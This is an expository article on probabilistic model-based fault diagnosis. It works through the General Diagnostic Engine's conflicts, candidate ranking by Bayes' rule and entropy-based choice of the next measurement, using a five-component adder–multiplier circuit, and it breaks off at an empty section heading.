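# Probabilistic ranking of diagnoses and choosing the next measurement

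## A faulty circuit and the diagnoses that fit it

Model-based diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding the broken parts of a device by comparing readings taken from it with a description of how it should work. The description lists the parts, their connections and the correct behavior of each part. If the readings differ from those predicted from the description, something in the device has failed. Researchers developed the approach from the late 1970s onward, largely because they were dissatisfied with expert systems built on hand-written rules that link known symptoms to known faults. Such rules cover only the faults that somebody has already met or thought of, and they work poorly when a device has several faults at once.

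Several different sets of broken parts would usually explain a faulty circuit's readings equally well, so a diagnostician has to decide which set to believe and what to measure next. Johan de Kleer of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and Brian Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a program for making both decisions, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987). GDE ranks the competing explanations by the failure probabilities of the parts, then looks for the measurement that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Before it can rank the explanations, it must find the ones that fit the readings, and that step doesn't require probabilities.

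### The circuit

Their main example is a small arithmetic circuit that Randall Davis had already used in 1984. It has five components, a component being a part of the modelled device that is either working as specified or faulty. Three of them, M1, M2 and M3, are multipliers, and two, A1 and A2, are adders. The circuit takes five inputs, A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3, and produces two outputs, F and G. Between the multipliers and the adders run three internal quantities, X, Y and Z. If everything works, the values are:

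- M1 gives X = A × C = 6
- M2 gives Y = B × D = 6
- M3 gives Z = C × E = 6
- A1 gives F = X + Y = 12
- A2 gives G = Y + Z = 12

Both outputs should therefore be 12. On the actual device, F reads 10 and G reads 12. Nobody has yet measured X, Y or Z.

Note that M2 feeds both adders. Most of what makes the example interesting comes from that one shared connection.

### Two conflicts

The prediction F = 12 assumes that M1 outputs X = 6, M2 outputs Y = 6, and A1 adds them correctly. The observed value is 10, so at least one of these three components is faulty. The set (A1, M1, M2) is therefore a conflict, which is a set of components that cannot all be working given the observations.

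The reading at G looks like good news, since it agrees with the prediction. Yet it yields a conflict of its own, which appears once one reasons from the measured F instead of from the inputs alone:

1. Suppose M1 is working. Then X = 6.
2. Suppose A1 is working too. Since F = X + Y and F reads 10, Y must be 4.
3. Suppose M3 is working. Then Z = 6.
4. Suppose A2 is working. Then G = Y + Z = 4 + 6 = 10.

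But G reads 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working, and (A1, A2, M1, M3) is a conflict. M2 is not part of it, because Y was calculated from the output side without using M2. An adder cannot physically run backward, but its equation can be solved for an input as well as for the output, and de Kleer and Williams let their program use it in whichever direction yields a new value.

If M2 alone were broken and put out 4 instead of 6, both outputs would read 10. The correct reading at G is therefore evidence against M2 being the only faulty part.

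The correct reading does not prove that A2, M2 and M3 are working. Two errors can cancel, and a faulty component may give the right output for the current inputs. For example, an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, may be stuck at 1 and still give the right output as long as its input is 0.

Any set that contains a conflict is also a conflict, because the components in the smaller set still cannot all be working. It is therefore enough to keep the minimal conflicts, which contain no smaller conflict. The only minimal conflicts for this circuit are (A1, M1, M2) and (A1, A2, M1, M3).

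### From conflicts to candidate diagnoses

A candidate diagnosis is a set of components whose failure, with all the others working, is consistent with the observations. De Kleer and Williams write a candidate in square brackets, so [A2, M2] means that A2 and M2 are faulty and A1, M1 and M3 work. Every conflict contains at least one faulty component, so a candidate must include at least one member of every conflict. A candidate is minimal if no proper subset of it is a candidate.

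GDE builds the minimal candidates step by step as it finds conflicts. Before any output reading there are no conflicts, so the only minimal candidate is the empty set, meaning that nothing is broken. The conflict (A1, M1, M2) rules that out. GDE then adds each member of the conflict separately to the empty set, which gives [A1], [M1] and [M2].

The next conflict is (A1, A2, M1, M3). [A1] and [M1] each already contain one of its members, so they stay unchanged. [M2] does not, so the program extends it by each member of the new conflict, which gives [A1, M2], [A2, M2], [M1, M2] and [M2, M3]. [A1, M2] contains [A1] and [M1, M2] contains [M1], so neither is minimal. The remaining minimal candidates are [A1], [M1], [A2, M2] and [M2, M3].

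Each of these diagnoses describes a specific way the circuit could be failing. In one, A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10. In another, M1 multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 4. In the other two, M2 outputs 4, which accounts for F, and a second fault restores G to 12, because either A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 or M3 outputs 8 instead of 6. A minimal diagnosis need not be the smallest one, as Hamscher and Davis (1987) point out about all methods of this kind in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*. [A2, M2] is minimal even though [A1] has fewer members, because neither A2 alone nor M2 alone would fit the readings.

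Most earlier programs assumed a single fault. Under that assumption, the only candidates are the components common to all conflicts, here A1 and M1. Allowing multiple faults makes the search much larger. Each of the five components may be working or faulty, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible sets of faulty components. Each further component doubles the number, so fifty components give more than a thousand trillion.

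GDE keeps this manageable by never listing the sets one by one. With each value it deduces, it records the smallest groups of components whose correct working would imply that value. For example, it deduces Y = 6 from M2 alone, or from A2 and M3 together (reasoning back from G). When it deduces two different values for the same quantity, the components behind them form a conflict, which it can identify without repeating any calculation. If the program misses some deductions, it will find fewer conflicts and keep some candidates it should have dropped, but it will not discard a candidate wrongly. De Kleer and Williams concede that even the number of minimal candidates can grow exponentially in the worst case. They report that in practice one, two or three simultaneous faults usually explain the symptoms, and the work grows roughly with the square or cube of the number of possible faults.

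Working independently, Reiter (1987) defined diagnosis in formal logic in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* and proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every conflict. For this circuit, he obtained the same four diagnoses. His theory gives the step from conflicts to candidates a more rigorous basis, but it doesn't include the failure probabilities that GDE uses next.

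### Models of correct behavior only

The derivation did not require knowing how a multiplier breaks. The model contains statements of the form "if M1 is working, then X = A × C", but none about what a faulty M1 does. A faulty component may therefore produce any output, including the right one. This is convenient because a designer can usually specify what a part should do, but a complete list of the ways it can fail is much harder to compile.

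It also means that every superset of a candidate is a candidate. If [A1] fits the readings, so does [A1, M3], because a faulty M3 could still output 6. Of the 32 possible sets, 27 are consistent with both readings, and each of these is either one of the four minimal candidates or a superset of one. The reading at F rules out the empty set, [A2], [M3] and [A2, M3], and the reading at G rules out only [M2].

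de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, later worked out exactly when the superset property holds. It holds if every minimal conflict has the form "at least one of these components is faulty", and models of correct behavior alone can produce no other kind. Once the model restricts what a faulty component can do, the property may fail.

When models do not specify how faulty components behave, some candidate diagnoses are absurd. In a handbook chapter on model-based problem solving, Struss gives the example of a car whose starter and rear lights are dead while its head lights shine, all powered by the same battery. The sensible diagnosis is that the starter and the rear lights are broken. Models of correct behavior alone allow 21 other minimal candidates, including a dead battery together with a broken head light. A broken head light cannot shine without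 a working battery, but nothing in the models rules this out.

### What consistency leaves open

A set of faulty components is either consistent with the readings or not, and all 27 surviving sets are consistent. [A1] and [M1] each have one member, and both components appear in both conflicts, so further reasoning from the same two readings will not separate them.

Preferring the candidates with the fewest faults, as most engineers would, means assuming something about how often things break. That assumption cannot come from the circuit equations, and it can mislead. De Kleer and Williams work through a case with exactly these readings in which the true fault is the pair A2 and M2. M2's output is too low by 2, A2's sum is too high by 2, and the errors cancel at G.

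Choosing what to measure next runs into the same difficulty. Three internal quantities remain unread, and each minimal candidate implies a value for each of them, which follows from the components that the candidate leaves working:

| Minimal candidate | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| [A1] | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| [M1] | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| [A2, M2] | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| [M2, M3] | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Measuring X would separate [M1] from the rest, measuring Z would separate [M2, M3] from the rest, and measuring Y would split the four candidates into two pairs. De Kleer and Williams choose X because it is the only measurement that can tell [A1] from [M1], which they regard as by far the most probable candidates. Counting candidates alone would favor Y. Their choice is sensible, but it depends on probabilities that the conflicts do not provide. GDE derives these from the failure rates of the individual components.

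### What the method takes for granted

De Kleer and Williams explicitly assume that taking a measurement does not disturb the device and that a measured quantity keeps its value, so readings taken at different times can be combined in the same reasoning. The second assumption excludes components with memory, whose output depends on earlier events, and intermittent faults, such as a loose contact that works one day and fails the next. The two authors also treat the behavior of a faulty component as random, carrying no information about what is wrong with it.

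The method also depends on the readings being correct, which is not on their list. GDE enters F = 10 as a fact, with no underlying assumption that it could later withdraw. If F were really 12 and someone misread the meter, the program would produce the same four minimal candidates, and each would wrongly include a working part. Bregon (2013), in *Consistency-Based Diagnosis*, notes that imprecise measurements and model errors can also cause contradictions, and de Kleer and Kurien, in *Fundamentals of Model-Based Diagnosis*, list noisy observations among the field's open challenges.

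The model must also be correct. Hamscher and Davis point out that a program can only find faults in what its model represents. A stray splash of solder joining two wires on a circuit board is not a component, so a program whose model contains only the intended parts and connections cannot identify it, and may instead diagnose faults in several healthy parts. The model's correctness is probably the hardest assumption to check using the method itself, because a wrong model produces conflicts that look just like those from a broken device.

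A trained neural network is very different from a circuit, but its internal values can also be inspected. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the numbers it receives from earlier layers, using settings fixed during training. The numbers the network computes internally for a given input are its activations. Like X, Y and Z, they are intermediate values, but a large network has vastly more of them and no designer specified what each one should be. When a network goes wrong, one can still ask what went wrong inside and where to look. Researchers in mechanistic anomaly detection work on a version of this question when they try to flag outputs produced by an unusual internal process.

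## From component failure rates to a ranking of diagnoses

GDE ranks the 27 sets of faulty components that fit F = 10 and G = 12 by probability. It starts with each component's prior failure probability, which is the probability that the component is faulty before anyone has measured this device. An engineer can get these numbers from the manufacturer or by observing similar parts. GDE then calculates the probability of each set from these numbers, the circuit model, the rules of probability and an assumption about what broken components do.

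### The prior probability of a candidate

De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently, so a fault in one makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely. They add that allowing for dependent failures would take a great deal of data. Under this assumption, the prior probability of a candidate C is a product with one factor per component:

P(C) = (product of p over the components in C) × (product of 1 − p over all the others)

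Here p is the component's failure probability. In the worked example, every component has p = 0.01. The candidate [], in which nothing is broken, then has a prior probability of 0.99⁵ = 0.951. The prior probability is 0.01 × 0.99⁴ = 0.0096 for [A1] and 0.01² × 0.99³ = 0.000097 for [A2, M2].

Each extra fault replaces a factor of 0.99 with a factor of 0.01, which divides the probability by 99. The preference for few faults therefore follows from the arithmetic and doesn't need a separate rule. This preference can fail when components differ in reliability. If two parts each have a failure probability of 0.1 and a third has 0.001, a double fault in the first two is about twelve times as probable as a single fault in the third.

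If every p is below one half, adding a component to a candidate lowers the candidate's probability, so the most probable candidate is minimal. Other minimal candidates may still be very improbable.

The most probable single candidate can have far fewer faults than the device is likely to have. In a device with 1,000 components and p = 0.01, the most probable candidate before any reading is that nothing is broken. But its probability is only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the expected number of faults is ten. Each particular set of ten faults is far less probable than the empty set, but there are so many such sets that together they are far more probable.

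### Updating on a reading

When a reading comes in, GDE revises the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of evidence:

P(C | reading) = P(reading | C) × P(C) / P(reading)

The left-hand side is the posterior probability of the candidate. P(reading | C), the likelihood, is the probability of getting this reading if exactly the components in C are faulty. It can take three values:

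- 0 if C implies a different value for the measured quantity, in which case GDE drops C for good
- 1 if C implies the value that was read
- 1/m if C implies no value at all, where m is the number of values the quantity could have

P(reading) is the sum, over all candidates, of likelihood times current probability. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. These posteriors then serve as the priors for the next reading.

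The 1/m case arises because the model does not restrict what a broken component outputs. De Kleer and Williams set m to 16 in their example, so the candidate [A2] gives every possible reading of G a probability of 1/16. They rightly call this estimate "suspect", since a multiplier with one stuck wire would produce some wrong values much more often than others. They also mention that one could assume a faulty component always shows its fault, which would make the correct value less likely than the rest. They rejected this assumption because a broken component may still give the right output for the current inputs.

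### What the circuit model replaces

Bayes' rule had been used in medical diagnosis since the early 1960s, when Homer Warner became the first to apply it there, according to *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Borst, 1999). *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) describes a program for congenital heart disease that worked in steps, much as GDE does. At each step, it updated the probability of each disease using the findings so far, then either requested another test or settled on a diagnosis. The underlying system was not specific to medicine, and *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) names machine failure as another problem of the same kind.

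The difference is what the user had to supply. Gorry's system needed the prior probability of every disease, the probability of each finding given each disease, the cost of every test, and how harmful it would be to mistake any disease for any other. Borst reports that the heart program covered 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms. That makes up to 35 × 57 = 1,995 conditional probabilities, even when each finding is treated separately.

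Symptoms of the same disease often occur together, so a program that counts them as independent evidence will become too confident. But allowing for every possible dependence requires a very large table of probabilities. De Kleer and Williams cite a figure of 2,420 conditional probabilities for just 10 hypotheses and 5 tests with two outcomes each. One way to get this figure is to count each test as positive, negative or not yet done, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states of knowledge. Leaving out the state with no results gives 242, and each of the 10 hypotheses needs a probability for each of these. If a patient may have any combination of the 10 diseases, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses, and the table needs 247,808 probabilities.

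In *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, Charniak (1983) listed reasons most researchers in medical artificial intelligence had rejected Bayesian methods, among them that the methods needed either an impossible number of parameters or absurd independence assumptions. Gorry's system partly avoided this problem by letting users declare particular relationships, for instance that two findings never occur together. Szolovits and Pauker recall in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that Gorry too had turned away from the older probabilistic methods by the early 1970s.

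Even a table of manageable size is hard to fill in well. Borst found that the heart program gave the correct disease an average probability of 0.69 when the disease had more than ten cases, but only 0.26 when it had ten or fewer. He says this may be chance, but suggests that the program's medical knowledge may have been better for the common diseases.

GDE has no such table because it computes the likelihoods from the circuit. If M1, M2 and A1 work, F must be 12, and no statistics are needed to work that out. A full table for this circuit would need 8,192 probabilities for each choice of inputs, one for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of output readings under each of the 32 possible sets of faulty components. GDE needs five failure probabilities and the number m. This reduction depends on having an accurate model, which engineers usually have for a circuit because somebody designed it, but doctors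 do not have for a patient.

Medical researchers later found their own way to reduce the number of probabilities needed. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991), for example, recasts a large store of knowledge about internal medicine as a belief network, a graph that requires probabilities for each finding only in relation to the diseases linked to it.

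### The circuit, reading by reading

De Kleer and Williams track the candidates' probabilities in their example of two canceling faults, in A2 and M2. Instead of using the 1/m rule, they give a likelihood of 1 to every candidate that the reading does not contradict, so a reading only eliminates candidates and the remaining ones keep their relative probabilities. They write that, in practice, this shortcut greatly simplifies the computation and rarely affects the number of measurements required. The table shows the leading candidates after each reading, first with the shortcut and then with the full 1/m rule for m = 16.

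| Latest reading | Leading candidates | With the shortcut | With the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | [] | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| F = 10 | [A1], [M1], [M2] | 0.323 each | 0.323 each |
| G = 12 | [A1], [M1] | 0.478 each | 0.496 each |
| X = 6 | [A1] | 0.942 | 0.996 |
| Y = 4 | [A2, M2], [M2, M3] | 0.488 each | 0.497 each |
| Z = 6 | [A2, M2] | 0.970 | 0.998 |

The reading F = 10 eliminates every candidate in which A1, M1 and M2 all work. The remaining candidates have a combined prior probability of 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297. Dividing the prior of [A1], 0.0096, by this total gives 0.323, and [M1] and [M2] get the same value. The full rule gives the same result because none of the remaining candidates predicts a value for F, so the factor 1/16 applies to all of them and cancels.

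Observing G = 12 then eliminates [M2], because [M2] implies G = 10. Its probability is redistributed among the remaining diagnoses in proportion to their own probabilities, which brings [A1] and [M1] to 0.478 each. Observing X = 6 eliminates [M1], because [M1] implies X = 4, and [A1] rises to 0.942. The next most probable diagnoses are six double faults at about 0.0095 each. They include the true diagnosis, [A2, M2], and also [A1, M3], which is not a minimal candidate.

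At this point the program assigns a probability of 94% to a fault in A1, which is working correctly. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches some threshold, for example 0.9, and that the threshold should be higher if a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. With a threshold of 0.9, a technician would now replace A1 and find that F still reads 10.

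[A1] implies Y = 6, so measuring Y = 4 reduces its probability from 0.942 to zero. M2 must be faulty, and since G still reads 12, at least one of A2 and M3 must be faulty too. The double faults [A2, M2] and [M2, M3] each have probability 0.488. The first implies Z = 6 and the second Z = 8, so measuring Z = 6 raises the probability of [A2, M2] to 0.970. The remaining 3% belongs to candidates that add further faults to A2 and M2, and no unmeasured quantity in the circuit could distinguish these from [A2, M2].

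GDE's arithmetic was correct when it ranked [A1] first. A diagnosis with a probability of 0.942 should still be wrong about once in seventeen times, and de Kleer and Williams chose this fault because it is unusual, so the example cannot show how often the top-ranked diagnosis is wrong in practice. The example does illustrate why GDE keeps improbable candidates, because measuring Y = 4 could raise the probability of [A2, M2] only if GDE had not discarded it.

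The full rule would have made the program more confident in the wrong answer, at 0.996, because [A1] implies G = 12, whereas [A2, M2] only allows it. If a broken adder is equally likely to output any of 16 values, the two faults cancel at G only one time in 16. After X = 6, the odds of [A1] over [A2, M2] are therefore 99 to 1 with the shortcut and 1,584 to 1 with the full rule.

The shortcut discards this kind of evidence. The Monty Hall puzzle, one of the examples in *Updating Probabilities*, involves a similar mistake. A game show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door. The other two doors are not equally likely to hide the prize, because the host's choice depended on where it was. A contestant who merely crosses off the opened door misses this and treats them as equally likely. For the same reason, a candidate's probability depends on how strongly it predicted a reading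 as well as on whether it survived.

De Kleer and Williams defend the shortcut by arguing that candidates that predict no value tend to have many faults and therefore a low prior probability. In this example, the shortcut never changes which candidates rank highest. Whether the larger or smaller figure is more accurate depends on how evenly the outputs of real broken adders are spread over the possible values, which the model does not specify.

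### The most suspect component

Someone holding a replacement part may care less about the exact set of faults than about whether one particular component is broken. That probability is the sum of the posteriors of all the candidates that contain the component. It is called the component's marginal probability. With the shortcut, the marginals in the example develop like this:

| Latest reading | A1 | A2 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
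|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 10 | 0.337 | 0.010 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.010 |
| G = 12 | 0.498 | 0.015 | 0.498 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| X = 6 | 0.981 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Y = 4 | 0.010 | 0.503 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.503 |
| Z = 6 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 |

After X = 6, the probability that A1 is faulty is 0.981, higher than the 0.942 for [A1], because it includes cases where other components are faulty too. A row of the table can add up to more than 1, since several components may be faulty together. Because of the shortcut, M1's probability only returns to its prior of 0.010, even though X = 6 is the correct output for M1. Under the full rule it would fall to about 0.0006, because a broken M1 would have had to produce the correct value by chance.

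Marginal probabilities do not show which faults occur together. After measuring Y = 4, A2 and M3 each have a 0.503 probability of being broken. The probability that both are broken is about 0.005, because a fault in either one is enough to explain the reading at G. Multiplying the marginals as if the faults were independent would give about 0.25.

Some medical programs calculated only the marginal probability of each disorder. *Abductive reasoning in multiple fault diagnosis* (Finin and Morris, 1989) describes one of them, MEDAS, an emergency-room system with 50 disorders and nearly 600 symptoms that did not evaluate combinations of disorders. MEDAS gave the physician a ranked list of disorders, and the physician had to decide how many of them the patient had.

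### What "most likely diagnosis" means

In the five-component circuit, the component with the highest marginal always belongs to a leading candidate, but this is not true in general. In *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, first presented in 1990, Poole and Provan (2013) compared several definitions of the most likely diagnosis and found that these definitions give different answers from the same data.

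Their example is a circuit with four gates, a, b, c and d, which should all be open but may be shorted. Current flows if a is shorted, or if b and at least one of c and d are shorted. The gates fail independently, with prior probabilities of 0.016 for a, 0.1 for b, 0.15 for c and 0.1 for d. The problem is to find the most likely diagnosis after observing a current.

- If there is only one fault, it must be a, since no other gate can let the current through alone.
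- The gate most likely to be shorted is b, with a probability of 0.632, ahead of c at 0.439 and a at 0.409.
- The most probable complete description of the circuit is that b and c are shorted while a and d are fine, at 0.34. The description in which only a is shorted comes to 0.28.
- If one asks only for enough faults to account for the current and leaves the other gates open, the answer is a again. Its probability is 0.409, against 0.383 for b and c together.

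These answers are all calculated correctly, but they are the probabilities of different statements, and Bayes' rule does not determine which statement one should ask about. Poole and Provan group GDE with the methods that give the last answer. However, GDE's product formula includes a factor of 1 − p for every component outside the candidate, so it ranks complete descriptions. For this circuit, it would favor b and c. Judea Pearl had the same aim in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, where he treated the adders and multipliers as a network of causes and effects and looked for the set of faulty components most likely to have caused F = 10 and G = 12.

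Ranking complete descriptions has its own weakness, because the winner can depend on how finely one describes the world. Poole and Provan imagine a patient who has either flu or yellow fever. Suppose flu has a probability of 0.8 and yellow fever 0.2, and the doctor adds a variable for which of ten places the patient was in two weeks ago. If the flu probability spreads evenly over the ten places, at 0.08 each, while nearly all the yellow fever probability falls on Africa, the most probable complete description becomes "yellow fever, was in Africa", although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. The same can happen with circuits. If an engineer models M1 as ten smaller parts, each with a failure probability of 0.001, no single-fault candidate within M1 will have more than about a tenth of the prior probability of [A1], even though M1 as a whole is about as likely to be faulty as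 before.

Poole and Provan conclude that the best diagnosis depends on what it will be used for. They illustrate this with repairs to their four-gate circuit. If replacing a shorted gate earns a dollar and replacing a good one costs a dollar, only b is worth replacing, because it is the only gate with a probability of being shorted above one half. Replacing only b makes little sense if the aim is to get the circuit working, since b cannot be the only fault. If leaving a shorted gate in place also costs ten dollars, it pays to replace all four gates. And if repairs to a and d affect each other, the technician needs the probabilities of the four combinations of states of those two gates, which none of the standard definitions provides.

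Much of this objection concerns what a program reports at the end, and GDE's calculation can accommodate it. Poole and Provan themselves point out that the probabilities of the complete descriptions determine all the others. The marginal probability of b, the joint probability of a and d, and the expected value of any repair are all sums over the list of complete descriptions. A program can therefore serve different purposes if it keeps the whole list instead of reporting only the most probable one. For large devices, GDE has to leave out the least probable candidates, which makes the sums approximate.

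Choosing a repair also requires knowing what each action costs and what each outcome is worth, which failure rates cannot supply. *Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty* (1994) values an observation by its expected effect on later repairs, and adds the costs of observation and repair together. Gorry's earlier medical program similarly weighted misdiagnoses by their severity. In one example that Borst quotes, calling a malignant tumor benign counted as ten times worse than calling a benign one malignant.

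Poole and Provan concede that their approach gives no diagnosis without a goal and a set of values, and that it may not produce an understandable answer to the question "what is wrong?". De Kleer and Williams do have a goal, although they state it as part of their method for choosing measurements. They want to identify the faulty components with as few measurements as possible, treating every measurement as equally expensive. For that purpose, it is reasonable to rank complete descriptions. The probabilities of the lower-ranked diagnoses matter as much as which diagnosis ranks first, because they determine how much another measurement could still change the ranking.

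## Choosing the next measurement by expected entropy

After F = 10 and G = 12, [A1] and [M1] share nearly all the probability, and X, Y and Z are still unread. In principle, a program could find the best plan by building a decision tree of every measurement, every reading it might give, every measurement that could follow, and so on until one candidate remains. De Kleer and Williams judged that this would take too much computation, so GDE uses one-step lookahead. For each unread quantity, it considers the possible readings and how much uncertainty, measured as entropy, each would leave. It then picks the quantity with the lowest average entropy.

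### Entropy as a number of measurements

The entropy of a set of candidates is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the candidates and p is the probability of each. H is zero when one candidate is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and natural logarithms, which GDE uses, give nats. One bit is 0.693 nats.

Entropy is a reasonable estimate of how many measurements are still needed. If every measurement split the candidates into two equally probable groups, a candidate with probability 1/8 would take three measurements to isolate, and a candidate with probability p would take log₂(1/p). The average of these numbers, weighted by each candidate's probability, is the entropy H. For example, four candidates with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 take 1, 2, 3 and 3 measurements, which averages 1.75, and their entropy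 is 1.75 bits. Very improbable candidates add little to H because they are rarely the true one, and very probable candidates add little because they take few measurements to isolate.

Information theorists have made this exact for the game in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes/no questions to identify it. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) proves that the best strategy needs between H and H + 1 questions on average, with H in bits, even under the usual rule that the last answer must be "yes". That result allows any yes/no question, but *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) shows that if the objects are numbered, questions of the form "is x less than c?" and "is x equal to c?" are enough to keep the average within H + 1.

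A technician has a much more limited choice of questions, because a meter can only be placed at certain points in the circuit. In the previous section's example, the candidates still have an entropy of 0.17 nats after X, Y and Z have been measured, and no remaining measurement can reduce it. So in a real device, H is only a guide to the number of measurements left.

### What each candidate predicts

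To evaluate a measurement, GDE groups the candidates by the value v that each predicts for the quantity. Candidates that predict no value form a separate group, U, for "uncommitted".

For X, the candidates that leave M1 working predict 6. Most of those in which M1 is faulty and A1 works predict 4, because F = 10 and Y = 6 leave no other value. A candidate such as [A1, M1] predicts nothing, since a broken multiplier feeds a broken adder and X could be anything. The possible readings would have these consequences:

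- X = 6 would leave [A1], [A2, M2] and [M2, M3] as the minimal candidates.
- X = 4 would leave only [M1].
- Any other value would leave [A1, M1], [A2, M1, M2] and [M1, M2, M3].

The probability of reading v is the total probability of the candidates that predict v plus an equal share of U:

p(v) = p(candidates predicting v) + p(U)/m

Here m, the number of values the quantity could have, is 16. With the probabilities from the previous section, the candidates predicting X = 6 have a total probability of 0.502, those predicting X = 4 have 0.493, and U has 0.005. GDE therefore assigns almost equal probabilities to 6 and 4, and a total of 0.4% to all other values.

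The program can put a candidate in U only because it missed a deduction. De Kleer and Williams give the example of an inverter whose rule derives the output from the input but not the input from the output. If the output reads 1, the program fails to predict that the input is 0 and so does not evaluate it as a possible measurement. The program also cannot represent a conclusion such as "x is not 1". Both gaps make U larger than it should be and distort the comparison between measurements. De Kleer and Williams say that removing them completely would take too much computation.

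### The expected entropy

GDE can calculate the expected entropy without nearly all of the computation in the obvious method, which is to update every candidate for each possible reading, compute the new entropy and average the results.

Suppose the reading is v. By Bayes' rule, a candidate's new probability is its current probability p times its likelihood L (1, 0 or, for candidates in U, 1/m), divided by p(v). The logarithm of the new probability is therefore log p + log L − log p(v). When one averages over all readings, each of these three terms adds up to something simple:

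1. The log p terms add up to the current entropy H, because each candidate's likelihoods sum to 1 over the possible readings.
2. The log L terms are zero for candidates that predict a value, since log 1 = 0. For a candidate in U, each of the m readings contributes (1/m) log m, or log m in all. Together the candidates in U contribute p(U) log m.
3. The log p(v) terms add up to Σ p(v) log p(v), which is negative or zero.

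The expected entropy after the measurement is thus

Hₑ = H + Σ p(v) log p(v) + p(U) log m

where the sum runs over the possible readings. For X, the numbers are 0.942 − 0.730 + 0.014 = 0.226 nats, so reading X should remove about three quarters of the present uncertainty.

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the current probabilities, so GDE never has to construct the posteriors that would follow from each hypothetical reading. De Kleer and Williams call this "somewhat surprising". They add that the method also works for quantities with infinitely many possible values, because only finitely many are predicted and all the unpredicted values lead to the same entropy.

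The formula is simple because the likelihoods are simple. In a typical scientific experiment, the outcome is a continuous quantity whose overall probability is hard to compute. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe the usual solution, which is to simulate many outcomes and run a second simulation for each one. They regard the computation required as historically the main barrier to choosing experiments this way. They also note that the difficulty largely disappears when an outcome can take only a few values, as in a digital circuit.

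Expected entropy is an average, so a particular reading can leave more uncertainty than before. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) makes the same point about experiments in general. In the five-component circuit, the entropy before any output reading is 0.28 nats, because the device is probably fine. The reading F = 10 is useful because it shows that something is certainly broken, but it raises the entropy to 1.27 nats because there are now three likely causes.

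### Information gain and GDE's cost

The information gain of a measurement is the expected fall in entropy, H − Hₑ. Rearranging the formula gives

gain = −Σ p(v) log p(v) − p(U) log m

The first part is the entropy of the reading, which measures how uncertain one is about what the meter will show. The second part is the uncertainty that would remain if the true candidate were known. Knowing the candidate determines the reading unless the candidate is in U, in which case all m values remain equally likely. Subtracting the second part from the first leaves the uncertainty about the reading that comes from not knowing the diagnosis. Reading the meter narrows down the diagnosis because it resolves that uncertainty.

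Without the subtraction, a measurement could score highly because its reading is hard to predict, even if it wouldn't help identify which parts are broken. Suppose M1 is known to be broken and no other reading constrains X. All 16 values are then equally likely, so the entropy of the reading is ln 16 = 2.77 nats, the highest possible. But every candidate is in U, so the subtracted term is also 2.77 nats and the gain is zero.

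Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between the diagnosis and the reading. It is symmetric, so learning the reading is expected to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis by as much as learning the diagnosis would reduce uncertainty about the reading. The second reduction is often easier to calculate, and GDE's formula uses it. De Kleer later adopted the statisticians' term, and *A unified information criterion for evaluating probe and test selection* (Liu, de Kleer and colleagues, 2008) proposed mutual information as a common standard for comparing measurements with other diagnostic actions.

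Choosing the quantity with the most uncertain reading, without subtracting the second part, is safe only if that part is the same for every quantity. In *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction*, Siddiqi and Huang (2014) always measured the wire in a digital circuit whose value had the highest entropy, and reported that this "did not work very well". They blamed the very large number of improbable diagnoses, and removing diagnoses with many faults reduced the number of measurements in almost all cases. They got a similar improvement by first choosing the component most likely to be broken and then measuring whichever of its wires had the highest entropy. The missing subtraction may also have contributed to the poor results, because their model assumes that a broken gate outputs 0 or 1 at random.

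GDE reports a cost, which is one minus the gain in natural logarithms:

cost = 1 + Σ p(v) ln p(v) + p(U) ln m

The 1 stands for the measurement about to be made, and the gain is the number of later measurements it should save. A cost of 1 therefore means that the measurement is expected to yield no information. Counting the gain in measurements requires each measurement to have e ≈ 2.718 equally likely outcomes, which de Kleer and Williams admit is impossible, but the units do not affect the ranking.

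The cost is lowest, at 1 − ln m, when every candidate predicts a value and all m values are equally likely. For a wire that carries 0 or 1, this minimum is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. For a quantity with 16 values, it is about −1.77. The 1987 text incorrectly states that a cost of 0 is ideal because it indicates perfect information gain. In a corrected version dated October 2006, de Kleer and Williams replaced that remark with the bound 1 − log m and noted that costs can be negative.

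The cost formula also looks different in the two versions. In 1987 the sum covered only the n values that some candidate predicts, with two further terms for the rest:

Σ p(v) log p(v) + p(U) log p(U) − (n p(U)/m) log(p(U)/m)

Each of the other m − n values has probability p(U)/m. Including their terms explicitly in the sum turns this expression into the 2006 formula, so the two give identical costs and rankings. The corrected version mainly makes the derivation possible to follow, by writing out the algebra that the original compresses into a few lines.

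### A chain of inverters

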